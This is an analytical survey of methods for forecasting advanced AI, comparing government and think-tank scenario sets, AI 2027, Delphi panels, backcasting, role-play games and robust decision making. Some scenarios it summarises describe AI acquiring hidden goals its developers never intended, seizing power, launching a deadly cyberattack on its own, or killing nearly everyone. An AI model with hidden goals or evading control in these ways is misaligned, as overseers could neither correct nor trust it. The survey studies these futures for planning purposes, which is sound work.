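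- In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", open-source developers release highly capable agents that people misuse or lose control of.
- In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", companies automate jobs with capable but narrow systems, and the public turns against them.
- In "AI 'Wild West'", many different groups, including authoritarian states, run moderately capable systems, some designed for malicious use.
- In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", one system may have become so general that nobody can test it for every use.
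- In "AI Disappoints", progress is slower than expected and investors look elsewhere.

The office left any new action by the British government out of its scenarios, so that officials could test their own policies against each future. It also left out largely benign futures, because most of the experts thought good outcomes would require government action.

Part of this scenario set is already out of date. At the lowest capability level for 2030, AI still works by "call and response" under human oversight, but by 2026 leading models were working as agents for hours at a time. The scenario "AI Disappoints" now looks very unlikely. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", open-source developers combine several narrow systems in the late 2020s, and the resulting autonomous agents take people by surprise. Agents arrived sooner than that, and large companies built the leading ones.

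In June 2026 the Government Office for Science replaced the whole set with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The new report treats job losses and the use of AI as separate uncertainties, bringing the total to six, and scores each from 1 to 5. Higher scores mean more capable AI, wider access, better security, more use, more job losses and more cooperation.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Use | Job losses | Cooperation |
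|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Even a capability score of 1 describes systems considerably better than those of early 2026. In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. People stay involved in most tasks in Augmented Growth, while in Transformation Economy companies replace them with AI and much of the profit leaves Britain. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly everything from 2029, and the leading system has acquired hidden goals that its developers never intended.

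AI may reach the abilities described in the two middle scenarios well before 2030. The best system can already complete about two-fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. In Slow Burn, AI still struggles to produce new insights in 2030. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis five months after the office published that scenario, which is some evidence against it. The proof doesn't rule the scenario out, because Alpöge took part and Slow Burn allows for AI to beat experts where a computer can check the answer.

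### Who decides what is inconsistent?

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five scenarios with two endings each. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) also presented it as a paper. The centre wrote the scenarios for policymakers and stopped updating them in April 2025. It started from 25 factors and kept nine, each phrased as a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. Another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the European Union, have a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models.

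Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The Centre for Future Generations describes four kinds of future that it excluded:

- AI does not greatly speed up AI research, and nobody knows how to make very capable systems share their developers' goals. The centre thought this problem less critical if AI stayed less capable.
- AI does not greatly speed up AI research, but the United States and China race to build it anyway.
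- One developer is at least a year ahead of all others, the American lead over China is less than a year, and there is no treaty.
- Anyone can download powerful models, and nobody misuses them on a large scale.

Of the eight possible answers to the questions about research, shared goals and the race, five survive. Seven of the eight survive for the leading developer, the American lead and the treaty, and three of the four for downloadable models and misuse. The ninth question is unrestricted, so the number left is:

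5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210

The centre cut the 210 futures to about ten by judging which were similar and which were relevant to policy. Even the four exclusions were not purely logical. The exclusion about the leading developer, which removes 64 of the 512 combinations, holds only if that developer is American. If a Chinese company were a year ahead of everyone, the American lead over China would be less than a year, and all three conditions could hold together. The centre also left out a future with downloadable models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers.

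| Scenario | What happens | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress stalls and AI settles into narrower uses | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem |
| Big AI | A few companies control very useful agents | The Agent Economy; Silicon Blackmail |
| Diplomacy | A serious AI incident leads countries to slow development | Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause |
| Arms Race | The United States and China compete for strategic advantage | Hot War; Multipolar World |
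| Take-off | AI automates its own development | The Cognitive Revolution; Loss of Control |

Plateau contains dated statements that can be compared with what happened. In the scenario, coding agents become routine in software teams by mid-2026, and something close to this occurred. But its central claim, that progress levels off by late 2026, with agents struggling with long tasks and investment drying up, was wrong, at least on timing. According to METR's figures, which the Government Office for Science quotes, the length of software task that AI could complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and in 2026 the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster than superforecasters had expected.

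A set in which every scenario came true would have been much too narrow, so one failure in five does not discredit this one. Events have not yet confirmed the fast scenarios either. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, which is still below the centre's threshold of a threefold acceleration.

The fast scenarios may also be slower than they look. The Centre for Future Generations assumes that the computing used in the largest training run grows 2.5-fold to 3.5-fold a year, depending on the scenario, and that growth generally slows as electricity, chips and data run short. Since 2010, it has grown four- to sixfold a year. Over four years, 3.5-fold annual growth multiplies computing by 150 and fivefold growth by 625. There are good reasons to expect a slowdown, but none of the ten scenarios shows what happens if the trend continues.

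### Fifteen million combinations

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University in the United States, tried to cover far more possibilities. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, divide the subject into 14 dimensions. Six concern the technology, including how fast it improves and whether it grows out of current methods. Three concern its surroundings, such as competition between countries, and five concern control, from technical safety to international governance. Each dimension has three or four possible conditions, which they multiply together:

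4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544

The reported total is 47 conditions, but the factors in this calculation add up to only 46. If one more dimension had four conditions instead of three, there would be about 20 million possible futures. The difference doesn't matter in practice, because nobody could examine either number of futures individually. Such a table is manageable because analysts can check pairs of conditions instead. With 46 conditions there are 981 pairs to check, which is a lot of work but feasible.

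The British office and the Centre for Future Generations asked experts to criticise drafts or vote on shortlists. Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts from government and the private sector, who rated how likely each condition was and how much it would affect security and stability. These experts were more uncertain about a future with one powerful AI agent, confident that many agents would operate alongside one another, and more concerned about AI that seeks influence or pursues the wrong goals.

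Events up to late 2026 fit the experts' expectation of many agents, since several companies sell agents that often work in teams. This is only weak support, because the experts did not have to date the conditions they rated, and a single dominant system could still appear later without proving them wrong. The framework is useful mainly because it makes omissions easy to find, since a critic can point to the missing row. But it does not produce stories that an official could remember in a meeting.

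### One path, month by month

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, takes almost the opposite approach, following a single detailed path that divides only near the end. They wrote it one period at a time, asking what would plausibly happen next, rather than starting from a table of combinations. They drew on trends, expert comments and role-play exercises. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates coding early in 2027 and then uses its AI to do research. Superintelligence follows by around the end of that year. In one ending, the company keeps racing against China and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and regains control of its AI, leaving a very small group of people with enormous power.

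Kokotajlo's median date was already 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, and in late 2025 he said "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. His 2026 forecast of 2028 was for the narrower milestone of automated coding. Because the title stayed the same, many people took 2027 to be the authors' best guess when it was closer to the early end of what they expected.

The path has nevertheless matched events better than Plateau so far. According to Todd, progress has been only somewhat slower than in the scenario. For early 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined AI assistants making a leading company's algorithmic progress 50% faster. METR's later estimate for Anthropic is at least as high, although it measures something slightly different. But the scenario's most dramatic events are still in the future, and it could be wrong about them even if it is right about coding agents in 2026.

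The fast scenarios in these studies are also less independent than they appear. The Centre for Future Generations consulted Kokotajlo and Lifland, took its upper limits for computing partly from *AI 2027*, and learned from a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. A ministry that finds an intelligence explosion in both the Centre's work and *AI 2027* should not count them as two separate pieces of evidence.

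### The world that receives the technology

All four studies describe AI in more detail than the society around it. Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024) argue in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society* that this is a serious mistake, and support their argument with a thought experiment about the atomic bomb.

Virmajoki and Laakkonen ask what would have happened if the science behind the atomic bomb had been ready by the early 1930s. The physicist Leo Szilard filed a patent on a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, and Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in December 1938. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan the following month, at the end of a world war, and a rivalry between two blocs then shaped what came next. In the early 1930s, by contrast, countries were suffering from the Depression, Hitler was coming to power, Japan was expanding in China,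 and the League of Nations could not restrain an aggressor. Governments might have used the bomb in regional wars, or fear of it might have prevented the Second World War. Virmajoki and Laakkonen argue only that the same weapon, arriving ten years earlier, would have had very different effects, and that nobody could have worked these out from physics.

They therefore recommend writing one set of scenarios for how AI might develop and another for how its setting might change, whether that setting is the whole world or a single university. The analyst then "injects" each AI scenario into each setting scenario, so five AI scenarios and four scenarios of society would give 20 pairs. For example, capable AI could produce mass protests over jobs if it arrives during a recession, but it could be welcome in a country whose workforce is shrinking.

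A sceptic can object that the bomb example is speculation in support of more speculation, because nobody has evidence about a history that did not happen. Virmajoki and Laakkonen reply that careful historians can tell plausible alternatives from far-fetched ones. They don't need to settle this, because their conclusion requires only that the effects would have been different, which is hard to deny. A greater difficulty is that AI may change its own setting. An AI boom could cause the recession that the analyst wants to inject AI into, and then the two sets of scenarios are no longer separate.

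Their criticism applies to the Centre for Future Generations. The centre's original 25 factors included a global economic crisis, a public backlash against AI and a Chinese move against Taiwan. It removed all three from the core list as "upstream" causes, which matter mainly because they influence other factors. Some return as events in individual stories, such as the invasion of Taiwan in Hot War, but the centre did not vary them systematically. The Government Office for Science acknowledges a similar limit, since none of its six uncertainties deals directly with matters such as loneliness, inequality or the quality of work.

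### Why detail makes a story seem likelier

A good scenario explains how each event leads to the next, and this can make readers overestimate it. Suppose that a story has five steps, and that each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is:

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

A scenario can be twice as likely to fail as to come true even if each of its steps is likely. People find this hard to grasp intuitively. In the conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described, people judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. "An AI system causes a large blackout by 2030" may seem less likely than "a trade war cuts off the supply of chips, a struggling company releases an unsafe agent, and it causes a large blackout by 2030". The second cannot be more likely, because every case of it is also a case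 of the first.

Montgomery and Nelson (2020) warn in *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper, that an AI scenario seems more likely the more vivid and detailed it is. They add that frightening stories lead people to ignore probability, and that officials given several scenarios still tend to anchor on one.

Scenario writers can reasonably reply that they do not need the whole story to come true. A planner usually cares about an outcome, and several paths may lead to it. If three different paths to a large blackout each have a 15% chance and no two can happen together, the chance of a blackout by one of them is 45%, even though each story will probably be false.

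The multiplication can also mislead in the other direction, by making a future look much less likely than it is. It is valid only if each 80% assumes the earlier steps have happened. If someone estimated the five steps separately and all of them depend on whether present methods can lead to AGI, they may well happen together, and the chance of the whole story could be as high as 80%.

The framework of Kilian and colleagues has a related weakness. They score a pair of conditions by averaging the experts' ratings of each. A pair in which one condition is almost certain and the other almost impossible therefore gets a middling likelihood score, although the pair cannot be more likely than its less likely condition.

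### Scenarios without probabilities

The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it because it wanted readers to think about each future and the decisions leading to it. The Government Office for Science placed likelihoods outside the scope of its study. Critics can object that this protects scenario writers from being wrong, since their accuracy can't be measured with a Brier score, which compares a stated probability, such as 30%, with the outcome.

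Montgomery and Nelson make a somewhat different complaint, about the practice of making predictions about new technology from fictional scenarios, which they call "futurethink". They say its practitioners ask how bad an event would be instead of how likely it is. They think this can be useful. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies did not act on warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, because they considered such a plot highly unlikely, and a scenario could have made them look at the consequences. But readers who are given no probabilities still treat some futures as more likely than others, without noticing and perhaps on the basis of a film. President Clinton increased spending on biological defence after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible plot.

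Authors can also introduce judgements of likelihood unnoticed. The Government Office for Science concludes from its five scenarios that the market for the most advanced AI "is expected to remain highly concentrated". Yet in one of them, Open Frontier, many companies and countries compete at that level by 2030. The office evidently thinks Open Frontier is less likely than the others in this respect, and officials would benefit from knowing that.

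The objection about checking can be partly answered. Anyone can compare a scenario's dated statements with events, as with Plateau and *AI 2027*, or check whether the actual future fell within the range covered by a set of scenarios. Builders could make both checks easier by listing a few observable signs of each scenario when they publish it. If they have no sound basis for a probability, it is reasonable not to give one, but they could still say which scenarios they consider least likely and why.

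### What the sets leave out

A reader who studies five futures may forget that others are possible. Montgomery and Nelson cite the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher, who reported that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although this was very unlikely. They think the famous story of an AI that destroys humanity to make paperclips similarly distracts people from more likely dangers, such as an AI that deliberately seizes power.

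Their remedy is a "minimal rewrite of the future", which avoids heroic assumptions about technology. In 2020 they warned against assuming, among other things, approaches to machine learning that did not yet exist, so the rule would probably have excluded an accurate description of 2026. It protects planners from far-fetched stories by discouraging them from considering large surprises, which are one of the main reasons for writing scenarios about AI.

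The British scenarios of 2024 show how a deliberate omission can affect the people who discuss them. Members of the public who discussed the five scenarios for the Government Office for Science found risks easier to imagine than opportunities and thought safety more important than capability. The office reported this as a finding about public opinion, which it may be, but the five scenarios had been chosen because they were difficult. The replacement set includes Augmented Growth partly to give a more balanced picture.

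The scores in the 2026 set show further gaps. Six uncertainties with five possible scores each allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, so most are necessarily missing, but the missing ones include futures that are central to current arguments about AI. Take-Off is the only scenario that scores 5 for capability, and it scores 1 for both security and cooperation. The set therefore has no scenario in which AI advances extremely fast and people keep control of it, so officials cannot use the set to explore what would bring that future about.

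None of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios combines highly capable AI with low use, though this is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, expect for the coming years. The Office admits that its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI will lead to more use, and that law, culture and organisations could prevent this. An official who reads only the stories could easily miss this caveat, so a sixth scenario with high capability and low use would have been more helpful.

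No procedure can remove this problem entirely, because someone has to choose the uncertainties before combining them. Outsiders can reduce it by looking for important futures that don't fit anywhere in the table, but only if the builders publish their lists and exclusions, as the British office and the Centre for Future Generations did.

### Stories that change the future

People who describe the future of AI may change it, an effect Sarma and colleagues call reflexivity. An optimistic forecast attracts money and talent, which may speed up AI development, while a pessimistic one may discourage investment and slow it down.

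Moore's law is a documented case of a forecast influencing the industry it described. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly. The American semiconductor industry later used the trend as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, so chipmakers, their investors and governments could plan around the same schedule. By 1996 Moore described it as "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew that it would fall behind if it did not keep to the curve. His testimony and the roadmaps are good evidence of the forecast's influence, but they do not show how much slower progress would have been without it. No roadmap could have kept the curve going if physics had forbidden smaller components.

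Reflexivity, the effect of a forecast on the event it predicts, makes forecasts of AGI harder to judge. Suppose AGI would arrive in 2040 if everyone expected 2040, but a widely believed forecast of 2030 attracts enough investment to bring AGI forward to 2035. Both that forecast and a sceptic's forecast of 2040 are then wrong, although the sceptic's would have been right if everyone had believed it.

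Scenarios can have similar effects without giving a date. Kanwisher argued that planning for surprise attacks encouraged the United States to keep nuclear weapons ready for immediate launch, which made accidental war more likely. A government that repeatedly reads about an AI race with China might likewise cut corners on safety to avoid losing, which would give China a reason to do the same. Nobody has measured whether AI scenarios have had this effect, but the risk is a good reason for scenario builders to include futures in which countries cooperate.

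Warning people about a harm can also lead them to prevent it. The British scenarios assume no new action by the British government and are meant to help officials decide how to act. If officials use them well, some of the harms they describe should never happen. Someone who compares the scenarios with the real 2030 could then easily conclude that they were bad guesses, even though they had worked as warnings.

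## What can weak signals, expert panels and role-play show?

Scenario builders can combine only the uncertainties that somebody has already thought of. To look for others and to work without a settled list of outcomes, foresight practitioners scan for early signs of change, question panels of experts, reason backwards from a chosen future, or ask people to act out a crisis.

### Weak signals

The management theorist Igor Ansoff popularized the term "weak signal" in 1975. He thought companies that waited until a threat was clear enough to forecast would often have too little time to respond. He advised them to react in stages, starting with cheap steps while the information was still vague.

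Horizon scanners look for such signals where new things tend to appear first, including research papers, patents, court cases and hobbyists' forums. They note anything that does not fit their expectations and group items that may have a common cause. To judge a signal, they ask what would follow if it grew, what might stop it growing, and what other signs should soon appear if it is real. They then look for those signs.

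One early sign of present AI appeared in April 2017. Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI had trained a neural network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The training included no labels showing which reviews were favourable, yet one of the network's 4,096 units tracked this closely. By learning to predict the reviews, the network had picked up part of their meaning. OpenAI built on this result, and in 2018 it released its first GPT model, which had learned to predict the text of thousands of books and belonged to the same line of work that later produced ChatGPT.

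The 2017 paper was public, so government horizon scanners could have read it. To see its importance, they would have had to guess that the effect would grow enormously with more text and computing, and a result about shopping reviews was weak evidence for that. Later that year Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's best-known researchers, and two colleagues published a new design called capsule networks. Capsule networks have remained marginal, but they got much more press attention, so it would have been hard to tell at the time which of the two papers was the signal.

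Scanners raise many false alarms because few of the items they log turn out to matter. Suppose they log 1,000 items, of which 10 will matter. They correctly flag 8 of those 10 and wrongly flag 99 of the other 990, or 10%. Only 8 of the 107 flagged items, about 7%, will matter. If they then put the 107 through a second, independent check with the same error rates, the share rises to about 39%. A single weak signal may therefore justify calling a specialist, but not something as large as a new ministry. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend watching several imperfect indicators of AI progress instead of one. The indicators have to be independent, though, so ten articles based on the same press release count as one.

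Foresight practitioners now use AI to help scan horizons, write scenarios and interpret weak signals, according to the World Economic Forum's *What AI’s role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025), which draws on a survey of 167 practitioners that the forum ran with the OECD. The paper also reports some unease about bias. A language model can read far more than a team of people can. But it learns from what most people write, so it may well miss a weak signal, which is weak partly because few people have written about it.

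### How a Delphi panel works

Horizon scanners can collect signs of change without choosing questions in advance, whereas the organiser of a Delphi panel must first choose the questions, or at least the topic. Nhokovedzo reviewed the literature on both methods in *A Comparative Analysis of Delphi Method and Horizon Scanning* and found more differences than similarities.

In a classic Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, the organiser calculates the median and the range containing the middle half of the answers, and asks those outside that range for their reasons. Everyone sees the figures and the reasons before answering again. The organiser stops after a fixed number of rounds or when the answers stop changing much. Anonymity lets junior researchers contradict famous ones, who can also change their minds without embarrassment.

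Some organisers have replaced the rounds with a Real-Time Delphi. The questionnaire stays open online for weeks, and participants can return as often as they like to read other people's comments and revise their answers. This is quicker, but a person who answers on the first day and never comes back gets no feedback.

### The Millennium Project's study of AGI

The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, used a Real-Time Delphi to ask how the world should govern AGI. The network's *Future AI* (2026) collects the results of the whole study. In the first phase, the organisers gathered the views of 55 "AGI leaders" from the United States, China, Britain, the European Union, Canada and Russia on 22 questions. In the second, 335 people from 65 countries took part in the Delphi, which produced 41 possible requirements for governing AGI globally and five models of an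 international body to do it. The organisers later added five scenarios for 2035.

Of the 55 experts, the team interviewed about 25 and "documented another 30", apparently from sources such as recorded talks (The Millennium Project, 2023). *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (Heinonen and Pättikangas, 2023) adds that the experts could choose which questions to answer. The first phase therefore collected opinions, some of them secondhand, and its results cannot be read as a poll of 55 people.

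The second panel was large, but most of its members may not have been AI specialists. The Millennium Project (2024) explains that the organisers also deliberately recruited politicians, international lawyers, diplomats, futurists and ethicists through the network's branches and contacts. It is also unclear how many people contributed to each result. A separate website, *Expert Panel Evaluation Results*, reports 229 respondents for the ratings of the five models, and perhaps about a hundred participants skipped that part. One of the models is a body in which people make strategic decisions and narrow AI systems carry out particular governance tasks.

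The Millennium Project's *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* warns that there is little time to set up effective governance, and that enforcement may need extraordinary powers, possibly including military ones. It also says that limits on research, though controversial, may be necessary. A Delphi panel cannot show that these proposals would work. Nobody has tried any of the five bodies, so there is no record against which to check a judgement that one of them would be "effective".

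### Is agreement evidence about the future?

Panel members can come to agree without learning anything. Suppose five experts first date AGI to 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2100, and in each later round everyone moves halfway towards the median to avoid standing out. After two such rounds, the earliest answer is the middle of 2037 and the latest is 2055. The range has shrunk from 70 years to less than 18, but the median is still 2040, so any error in it remains. Publishing only the final round would make the panel look much better informed than it was.

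A larger panel does not help much if its members share the same errors. When each of *n* experts makes errors with variance σ², and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, the error of their average has the variance:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If the experts' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), they almost cancel out when 335 forecasts are averaged. If ρ is 0.5, averaging ten forecasts reduces the typical error to 74% of a single expert's, and averaging 335 reduces it only to 71%. Experts on AI mostly see the same evidence, so ρ is probably well above 0. Similarly, the members of the panel that expected mining on the Moon by 2000 were well informed and were all living through the same space race.

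*An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) used language models as its panel. Their responses identified geopolitical tension, economic inequality, regulation and ethics as the main influences on generative AI. Unlike people, language models can complete many questionnaires without fatigue. But models with similar training data are likely to make similar mistakes, so agreement among them is little more informative than one model's answer.

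The same caution applies when several panels agree. In 2025, Alon and colleagues reviewed 13 Delphi studies of AI. If those panels shared an assumption, they could all be wrong together. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) advises readers to treat expert surveys as evidence of what people believe now, because all the estimates could be flawed in the same way. He adds that surveys don't show why people hold those beliefs. This second criticism applies less to Delphi studies, because their organisers ask for reasons.

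In a RAND comparison summarised by Think Tank Weekly, a Delphi workshop was slightly more accurate than a crowd of forecasters at predicting whether China would be able to make advanced chip-printing machines by 2026 and 2030. This is mildly encouraging for Delphi, but a small difference on one technology cannot establish which method is better, and engineers know much more about what such a machine requires than anyone knows about AGI.

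Agreement is therefore mainly evidence about the panel, unless its members had separate sources of information or similar panels have a good record. Evidence about the panel is sometimes useful. A treaty on AGI will need support from people who disagree about AGI, so it helps to know which of the 41 requirements both lawyers and engineers accept. But the panel would need to resemble the people who will negotiate the treaty, and volunteers from a network of futures researchers may not.

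Organisers of a policy Delphi, a variant that Murray Turoff proposed in 1970, try to draw out the strongest opposing positions and the reasons for them instead of seeking agreement. This seems better suited to strong AI. Sarma and colleagues likewise consider structured disagreement more useful than consensus, because officials need to know whether experts differ about facts, theories or values. Panellists who disagree about whether present methods can produce AGI might agree on a test that would settle the question, but more rounds would not resolve a disagreement about how much risk is acceptable.

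### Working back from a chosen future

Delphi panellists usually reason forwards from the present. In backcasting, a method that grew out of energy policy in the 1970s and 1980s, participants describe a future and then work backwards to the present, asking at each step what would have to happen just before. They usually choose a future they want, but they can also start from a disaster and look for points where someone could have prevented it.

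In *Entangled AI* (2024), Köves, Feher and colleagues used backcasting with a panel of AI experts. The panel's desired future included a kind of AI that serves nature, social well-being and justice in balance. They called it "entangled AI", a term borrowed from quantum physics, because they thought AI, people, society and nature would be closely connected. They were not predicting that anyone would build it. The exercise let the experts discuss what AI should be for, a question they might never have reached if they had started by asking when AGI will arrive.

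However, the idea of "balance" does not settle hard choices, such as whether to build a data centre that might speed up medical research but also drain a river. Another panel with different values could have started from a different future and worked backwards from it just as carefully.

Backcasting is more informative when the chosen future is specific enough that it could prove unreachable. In some RAND crisis exercises about rogue AI, players worked backwards to what the government should have done earlier, and two groups discussed fitting robots and other networked products with shutdown switches. Suppose the goal is that by 2035 a government can switch off any robot in the country. If robots last ten years, those sold since 2025 may still be in use then, and many of them have no such switch. The government would have to alter old machines, force their owners to scrap them, or accept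 a later date. Someone reasoning forwards from the present could easily miss that the deadline for fitting switches to all new robots has already passed. The players also worried about civil rights, and about security, since an attacker might use the switches too.

### Role-play and Intelligence Rising

Role-play makes participants respond to an opponent, which none of the methods discussed so far does. Avin favours it because people with different knowledge can explore a future together and face each other's decisions as they go. He concedes that it depends heavily on who takes part and how good the facilitator is, and that gaps in the players' knowledge can derail it.

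*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) collects the conditions under which earlier researchers thought role-play suitable: the outcome depends on several parties' decisions, nobody knows the full range of choices, and many complicated organisations may have to work together. The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong added that large changes should be likely and that the parties should be in conflict. Competition between countries and companies to build AGI meets all five conditions.

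Experiments also provide some support for role-play. Armstrong and two colleagues found that both experts and novices were very bad at predicting decisions in conflicts when they only imagined themselves in the other person's position. When people took the roles of the different sides and argued with each other, their decisions matched the real ones much more often. The researchers could measure this because the real parties had already decided, but nobody can yet make the same comparison for a race to AGI.

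By 2019 Avin and colleagues had tested their role-play game at more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants. In the early versions, players picked roles and could attempt almost anything, and a facilitator decided what happened. A game had four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. One three-player game ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a mostly contented public living on a universal basic income, and reports that someone had built AGI. Informed sources in the game were between 25% and 75% confident that the AGI was safe.

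Such free-form games were hard to compare, so the designers wrote firmer rules for what became Intelligence Rising. Eight players take the roles of the presidents and defence chiefs of the United States and China, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet and Tencent. Each organisation has a limited amount of "talent" to assign to research or products, openly or in secret. Players roll one die for each unit of talent they assign, and success with one technology unlocks the next. A score called "world chaos" records the instability their choices cause. Facilitators ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

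In almost every early game with these rules, players kept putting all the resources they could into more advanced AI, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had proved dangerous. Players often had to cooperate on safety for everyone to do well, and they found this easier if they had started early or faced a common threat.

The finding about cooperation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the designers decided how dangerous each technology would be. If they had made AI safe by default, players would have needed to cooperate less. The players' persistence is more interesting, since the rules allowed them to stop. But people playing a game with a tree of technologies to unlock probably want to unlock them, and a real president would have voters to consider. Avin and colleagues also acknowledge that they assumed rapid progress, partly to make the game more dramatic, though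 this assumption looks less extreme in 2026 than it did in 2019.

### The day after AGI

RAND's exercises are shorter and more like a government meeting. Its researchers had earlier used a format called "The Day After ..." for crises over nuclear weapons. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes how they adapted it to cyberattacks and ran a scenario about a conflict with Iran six times. In the AGI version, 10 to 16 people, often playing National Security Council members, spend two hours advising the American president on a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead. They need no preparation. Halfway through, they learn that the situation has changed, usually for the worse.

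In the Two Moonshots scenario, American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that the players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. A player who thinks of AGI as software that does most office work might expect years of gradual change, while one who thinks of it as a system that rapidly makes itself superhuman might expect to have only weeks. Players who believed that the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted the government to act more aggressively and bypass its normal procedures to save time. Those most worried about safety were more willing to give up some of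 the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

The players also wanted a way to verify a company's claim. This would have been useful eleven months after RAND published the report, when OpenAI and Nvidia executives announced AGI.

A second scenario, Robot Insurgency, opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) found that the players' response depended on who was responsible. If China was responsible, players saw an act of war and considered moving forces towards Taiwan. If an AI had acted on its own, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks, and they could hardly do both. In the second half, they learned that an AI was responsible. Across the four sessions, players asked for faster ways to trace an attack and listed measures that would make sense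 whoever was behind it, such as isolating possibly compromised data centres.

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers a third scenario, Viral Uplift, in which an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning.

| Scenario | Sessions | Players |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | About 60 to 96, at the usual 10 to 16 a session |
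| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 |

These are only part of the programme. When the first report came out, Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 sessions of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. With two-hour sessions, that comes to about 700 player places, or 13 to 14 per session, though some people may have played more than once. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

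RAND's sessions cannot show how likely any of these crises is, because its researchers choose the crisis and the players have to accept it. Girven describes the aim as preparedness, and by that standard it does not matter that the date set for the robot attack has passed without an attack. The sessions also cannot show which advice would have worked, because RAND writes the second half beforehand and the AI spreads regardless of what the players recommended in the first. Intelligence Rising is better in this respect because its players face the consequences of their choices, although a facilitator and dice decide what those consequences are.

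It is also uncertain how well the players stand in for a real council, partly because they knew that no lives were at stake. Of the 50 people in Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government principals or staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One session included no principals.

The finding about definitions is plausible, but the published results do not prove that definitions caused the advice. Players brought their own definitions, and someone who already favoured a tough line on China may have preferred one that made the matter urgent. RAND could test this by randomly assigning one definition to half of its groups and another to the rest, then comparing their recommendations.

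Role-play would need many sessions of the same scenario to show how common a response is. In all four sessions of Robot Insurgency, players wanted to shut down machines that might be infected. But even if only 47% of such groups would want this, all four groups would still want it about 5% of the time (0.47⁴). Smith and colleagues plan to judge which policies are best only once they have enough sessions of a scenario to identify trends.

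## How can anyone decide when the experts cannot agree?

The players in RAND's crisis exercises had two hours to advise the president and could not wait until they agreed about AGI. Real governments have longer, but they too will pass laws and set budgets before the experts agree. They can't choose a policy by maximising expected utility, because each group of experts would supply its own model and probabilities. Analysts who work on deep uncertainty start from the available policies instead. They test each policy against many futures, find out where it fails, and prefer one that rarely fails or does little damage when it fails.

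### Finding where a policy fails

The best-known version is robust decision making, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out in the 2003 RAND study that also defined deep uncertainty. A council planning a flood wall could follow it in five steps:

1. The council lists its possible policies, the uncertainties it cannot control, the model or models that connect them to results, and the results it cares about, such as spending and flood damage.
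2. Analysts run the model for each policy in hundreds or thousands of futures. Each future is a different combination of assumptions about sea level, sinking land, building costs and so on, and none has a probability.
3. The council decides what counts as failure, and a search program looks for the few conditions that most of the failures share.
4. The council changes the policy to cope with those conditions, and the analysts run it again.
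5. The analysts compare the best policies and calculate how likely the remaining failure conditions would have to be before a different policy became the better choice.

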